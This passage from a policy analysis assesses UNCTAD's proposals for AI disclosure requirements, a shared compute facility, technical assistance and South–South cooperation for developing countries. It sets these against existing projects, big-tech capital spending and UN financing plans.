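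| California's law | Catastrophic risks | Safety framework and model reports | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Safety and security risks | No | Yes, voluntary | None |

Each of UNCTAD's main elements therefore exists somewhere, but no arrangement combines them all. Employment is the largest gap. The Hiroshima questionnaire asks whether companies support research on workforce changes, but none of the four arrangements requires a company to assess how its own system affects jobs and wages.

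None of them requires companies to report on effects in developing countries either. The OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* comes closest. It asks whether a company publishes statistics on the use of its AI by region, sector and country, and whether it works with local groups to test models in under-represented languages. Both questions reflect the companies' New Delhi commitments and could produce useful information about poorer countries, but a company can answer "no".

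Organisations from thirteen countries that supported the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, were ineligible to report under it in January 2026. In a review published that month, Bogen and colleagues recommended admitting them all.

### Who could enforce disclosure for a small country

A fine or a ban works best against a company that needs the market. UNCTAD accepts that technology companies have more reason to cooperate with governments in large markets than with small countries, which may also lack the staff to regulate them. If a small country suspends a foreign AI service, local users can no longer use it, but the company may lose very little.

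UNCTAD proposes common international requirements, so that a company would face the same demands everywhere and could not ignore countries one at a time. It suggests discussing them in forums such as the Global Dialogue and the CSTD. Since neither forum can bind a company, the requirements would have force only where governments wrote them into national law. Companies would take them seriously only if some of those governments controlled large markets.

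Small countries could then benefit from enforcement elsewhere, but only if the reports covered their people. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, so a developer can comply without mentioning borrowers in Malawi. Common requirements would need to include results for each country where a system has many users. This would cost a large company little, since it probably already has usage data by country, but European and American legislators have no obvious domestic reason to demand it.

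A small government has more power as a customer. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments supporting the Hiroshima process could favour companies with meaningful reports when they buy AI. A ministry could go further and make disclosure a condition of the contract, including a second assessment after a year of local use. It would not have to wait for an international agreement, but it would need someone able to check what the company disclosed. A trustworthy outside audit would be especially valuable to such a ministry if the findings were public.

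## A shared AI facility and cooperation among developing countries

A ministry can check what an AI company discloses only if it has staff who understand the system and computers to test it on. UNCTAD's remaining proposals are meant to supply both. In its 2025 report, UNCTAD suggests a shared facility to provide the computing power needed to train and run AI models, a centre to provide technical expertise, and more South–South cooperation, which means cooperation among developing countries in technology, trade or training. This cooperation includes several looser arrangements that developing countries could start without waiting for either institution.

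### How the proposals would work

UNCTAD models the facility on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states jointly pay for machines that few could afford alone. Because computers, unlike a collider, don't have to be in one place, UNCTAD would spread the facility over centres in several countries, linked by fast networks and subject to common security rules. A university in Senegal could then run its work on whichever centre had spare capacity.

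This design suits small projects best. Separate sites can easily divide hundreds of jobs like adapting a speech model to Wolof. Training one very large model is harder to divide, because the chips must constantly exchange results and distance slows the exchange. The facility would therefore be better at helping many researchers than at "counterbalancing the power of technology giants", UNCTAD's other aim for it.

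The comparison with CERN is weaker on funding. CERN's members are mostly European states that pay for research by their own physicists, whereas the countries most able to pay for UNCTAD's facility would need it least. UNCTAD proposes no budget, contributors or rule for allocating computing time.

The centre for technical help would be modelled on the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network. When a developing country asks the climate centre for help with flood warnings, for example, the centre finds an organisation in its network of experts to do the work. An AI version could help a government test a model, negotiate a contract or write a national AI strategy. Demand for help with strategies should be high, since so few of the least developed countries have adopted one. However, the new centre would have to avoid duplicating the climate centre's work. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence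 Pledge* notes that the climate centre already helps run an initiative on AI for climate action.

For South–South cooperation, UNCTAD suggests regional innovation hubs, joint research and AI clauses in trade agreements. It also suggests that countries bargain as a group with cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two-thirds of that market. A small country buying alone mostly has to accept their standard terms, but a group of ten might get a discount and the right to move their data and models to another supplier. The trade clauses are riskier because UNCTAD does not say what they should contain, and a clause that guaranteed free data flows would weaken the control over data that many developing countries want.

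Digital public infrastructure means shared systems, such as identity registers and payment networks, on which governments and companies can build services. India has used such systems to give more than a billion people an official identity, and Togo used them during the pandemic to pay social assistance to about 450,000 people within a week. Neither example involved much AI, but a country with these systems has data that models can use and a way to deliver AI services. UNCTAD would extend this shared infrastructure to include data centres and on-demand computing.

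The facility's users could run open-source models on it. UNCTAD wants to connect the scattered collections of free models and data in repositories with common standards. This would cost little compared with buying chips, and it would be useful even if nobody built the facility.

### What existing projects have delivered

The projects that UNCTAD cited in April 2025 were mostly plans, and evidence of results since then is thin.

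| Project | Plan | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) | Wider access to leading supercomputers, with full operation by early 2025 | UN reports give no figures for computing time provided |
| BRICS study group on AI | Joint work on AI innovation by Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members | The group exists, and there is a BRICS summer school on AI |
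| China–Africa action plan (2024) | Cooperation in many fields, including AI | UNCTAD cites none for AI |
| AI programme of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | Regional training | A road map that includes AI skills |
| Artificial Intelligence for Development, Africa | Research networks, policy centres and university laboratories | Four research networks, two policy centres, a West African policy network and two laboratories |

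ICAIN, which began in Switzerland, is the closest existing project to a shared facility. A year after ICAIN's target date, the United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still described the project in terms of its aims and grouped it with initiatives that "lay the groundwork" for open science. Some researchers may have used computers belonging to ICAIN's partners, but that would not make it a global facility.

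The African programme has produced the most results, but it is not purely South–South, since Canada's public funder of development research set it up with Swedish aid. The ASEAN countries also rely on a richer partner. At an UNCTAD round table in October 2025, a South Korean deputy minister listed a digital project with ASEAN and an Asia–Pacific AI hub among his country's contributions, according to UNCTAD's *Harnessing artificial intelligence for inclusive and sustainable development* (2025). This outside money suggests that cooperation among developing countries has so far supplemented aid rather than replaced it, though it doesn't make the projects less useful.

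China made two institutional offers to developing countries in 2026. One is the World AI Cooperation Organization, although there is little evidence yet that it provides services to its members. The other is China's part in a UN-supported network of centres for AI capacity-building, launched in Geneva on 5 July. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) reports that the network has members from 19 countries and organisations, including Brazil, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Kenya and the African Union. Karim's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) reports that Guterres put the number of contributing countries at more than 20 later in July.

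The network resembles UNCTAD's proposed technical centre, but it launched with a cooperation framework and no common programme. Members were still planning to develop courses and widen access to open computing and data. So far, China has mainly delivered training. Fudan University says its AI governance centre has hosted visiting scholars, supported the BRICS summer school and taught a course on industrial AI for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The university is describing its own work, and attending a course is weak evidence of what participants could do afterwards.

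Chinese companies may have contributed more than either institution by releasing models that anyone can download. Those models are already in use, but the companies released them for commercial reasons and could stop releasing new ones.

Other projects are only starting. In October 2026, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative, starting with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). In November, the United States, Australia, India and Japan endorsed an accelerator to widen access to "trusted" AI in the Indo-Pacific. *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (EconoTimes, 2026) links it to a broader aid plan of more than $85 million.

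### The cost of computing

CERN's annual budget is about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (about $1.5 billion). Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026) reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The four companies' plans total up to $740 billion, almost 500 times CERN's budget.

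| Sum | Amount | Time in which the four companies would spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid plan linked to the Indo-Pacific accelerator | Over $85 million | 1 hour |
| Proposed UN fund for AI, lower figure | $1 billion | 12 hours |
| CERN's budget for a year | About $1.5 billion | 18 hours |
| Proposed UN fund for AI, upper figure | $3 billion | 36 hours |

The plans look realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which draws on company filings, puts the four companies' capital spending at $496.7 billion in the first three quarters. The filings do not separate AI from other data centres, so the comparison with CERN overstates the gap somewhat. Even if only half the money went to AI, the companies would still spend almost 250 times as much as CERN.

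If an advanced AI chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, a CERN-sized budget of $1.5 billion would buy 30,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. That would be a large research cluster, but the leading companies use several times as many chips. If the chips were divided equally among the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count, each would get about 250. CERN is funded every year, so a similar facility could grow, but after about five years it would also have to start replacing its oldest chips.

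The comparison is damaging if the facility is meant to rival the technology companies, but much less so if it is meant to help researchers adapt existing models. The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. A $3 billion fund would give each about $33 million. A country that spent a quarter of this on computing over four years could rent nearly 80 advanced chips around the clock, assuming $3 per chip per hour. That is enough to adapt an open model to a local language and test it properly, though not to run it for a whole population.

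Rich countries are subsidising computing for their own firms. Stan (2026), in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*, reports that Canada is adding C$700 million to its AI Compute Access Fund. This will bring the fund to C$1 billion, or roughly US$700 million, for a country of about 40 million people. The fund will also pay more when firms use computing owned and run in Canada. If Canada is worried about depending on foreign clouds, Malawi could reasonably share that worry.

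### Whether developing countries need their own computing

None of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train big models was in a developing country. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI thought it unrealistic to promise compute that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. It aimed instead to "put a floor under the AI divide" by securing a minimum of computing, data, models and training for countries that cannot otherwise obtain them.

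The Advisory Body's position partly overlaps with UNCTAD's proposal. It also wanted a global fund to support shared computing for developers in countries that lack it, and its proposed network of training centres would give researchers access to computers. The two disagree mostly about scale. A modest pool of computers would fit both proposals, but a facility meant to counterbalance Google or Microsoft would not.

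In its World Development Report for 2026, the World Bank argues that developing countries need neither large models nor big data centres. If so, even a well-run shared facility could be a poor use of aid, since the same money might do more good if spent on electricity, connectivity or teachers.

The UN's scientific panel came close to this view in November 2026, when it said that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity and that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that modest-cost language models can work well when developers combine open models, rented compute and carefully selected local data. It also found that data is the most reusable investment but currently attracts the least money. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*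 adds that task-specific applications in health and agriculture already have documented benefits.

UNCTAD now calls adapting existing models the realistic entry point for most developing countries. This favours the technical centre over a large facility. A country that wants to adapt a model to diagnose crop disease needs labelled photographs of local crops and agronomists who can spot mistakes. It also needs computing power, but that is the easiest part of the problem and takes a few rented chips rather than a supercomputer.

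One objection is that developing countries would remain dependent if they relied on other countries' models. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres warned that countries without AI capacity risk becoming "merely consumers of, or resource providers for" technologies designed elsewhere. They could lose the firms and skilled jobs that come with developing AI.

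A country's remaining dependence varies with what it borrows. It can keep using an open model it has downloaded even if the developer withdraws it, but it cannot make the developer release the next version or reveal the training data. Rented computing is less secure, because the supplier can raise its price and the supplier's government may be able to order it to cut off service. A shared facility would reduce the risks of renting, but it would reduce dependence on model developers only if it trained competitive models of its own, which the budget makes unlikely.

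The facility would also make its owners dependent on chip suppliers. According to figures that UNCTAD cites, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing, in the third quarter of 2024. Countries that jointly owned a data centre would still need Nvidia's products and, in many cases, the US government's permission to import them. Almost no country can therefore be fully independent. It is more useful to consider how easily a government could change suppliers, which depends heavily on contracts, local staff and control of the data. Pooled bargaining and technical help address these three things directly and would cost much less than a facility.

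### Exchanging one dominant supplier for another

South–South cooperation does not necessarily reduce dependence either. UNCTAD expects the more technologically advanced developing countries to share knowledge with the rest. In AI, that gives China by far the largest role, because it has more computing power than all other developing countries combined. A government that replaced American models, cloud services and training with Chinese ones would have no more control than before.

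The UN-supported network shows how a country that provides help can also gain influence. Fudan University says its centre led planning for the temporary secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules, and made proposals for the network's charter and main projects. Representatives of Senegal and India also led the preparations, and the membership is broad, so China does not control the network. But whoever drafts the rules and provides much of the teaching will probably influence which tools the students later use.

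American offers carry a similar risk. A programme for "trusted" AI will favour suppliers that Washington trusts. Competition between the two powers may still help poorer countries, because a government with two offers can ask for better terms, but only if it has not already built its public services around one of them.

In a third option, UNDP is working with the Swiss-based DFINITY Foundation on AI software that would help governments rely less on American and Chinese technology, according to Sputnik's *UN to Launch Program to Reduce Countries' Reliance on US AI Technologies* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story, but it attributes the news to Axios. Here too, governments would need to know whether they could maintain the software without DFINITY.

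### The search for money at the UN

The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page tracks the Global Digital Compact's request for voluntary financing options. Its only milestone is the submission of a report. The UN accurately marks this milestone "completed", but it could be met without any country receiving support.

Guterres's July 2025 report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. He proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1–3 billion, mainly to move countries out of the lowest tier within two to four years. Each country would get a minimum of skills, computing, data and models, along with a national strategy. For the poorest countries, he favoured a little local computing supplemented by cloud services, which differs considerably from a CERN for AI.

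Governments and philanthropists would provide most of the money. Guterres also suggested that technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. He cited as a precedent an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take more than twenty years. Governments that adopted the airline charge could also require passengers to pay it, whereas the AI contribution would be voluntary.

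The fund could also raise money through bonds modelled on vaccine bonds. Donors would make binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, investors would buy bonds backed by those pledges, and the fund could spend the proceeds at once. Vaccine bonds nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in the first five years it used them. Guterres considers bonds particularly suitable for AI data centres. This seems doubtful for the chips inside them, since donors could still be paying for hardware a decade after it became obsolete. Buildings, power connections and training would hold their value longer.

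An African summit had resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI, and the European Union had launched €200 billion of investment. According to the report, several such announcements had no clear source of money, though the United Nations did not say which ones. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from recent announcements. This is a good argument for a global fund, although a global fund would have the same difficulty finding donors.

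UNCTAD renewed its call for a shared facility at its ministerial conference that October. Grynspan (2025), in *UNCTAD16 ministerial roundtable*, again cited CERN as her example and said countries could share infrastructure they could not each reproduce. The ministers seem to have shown little interest. The official summary of the round table mentions shared facilities in only one clause, in the paragraph on Grynspan's remarks. The panellists it describes discussed skills, connectivity, regulation and national strategies.

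Guterres repeated the $3 billion target in New Delhi in February 2026. UN India quotes him as calling it "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". That is true of the largest companies, but it shows only that they could afford to contribute. No pledges to the fund were publicly known by early December 2026, though some may have gone unreported. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office. His successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the money.
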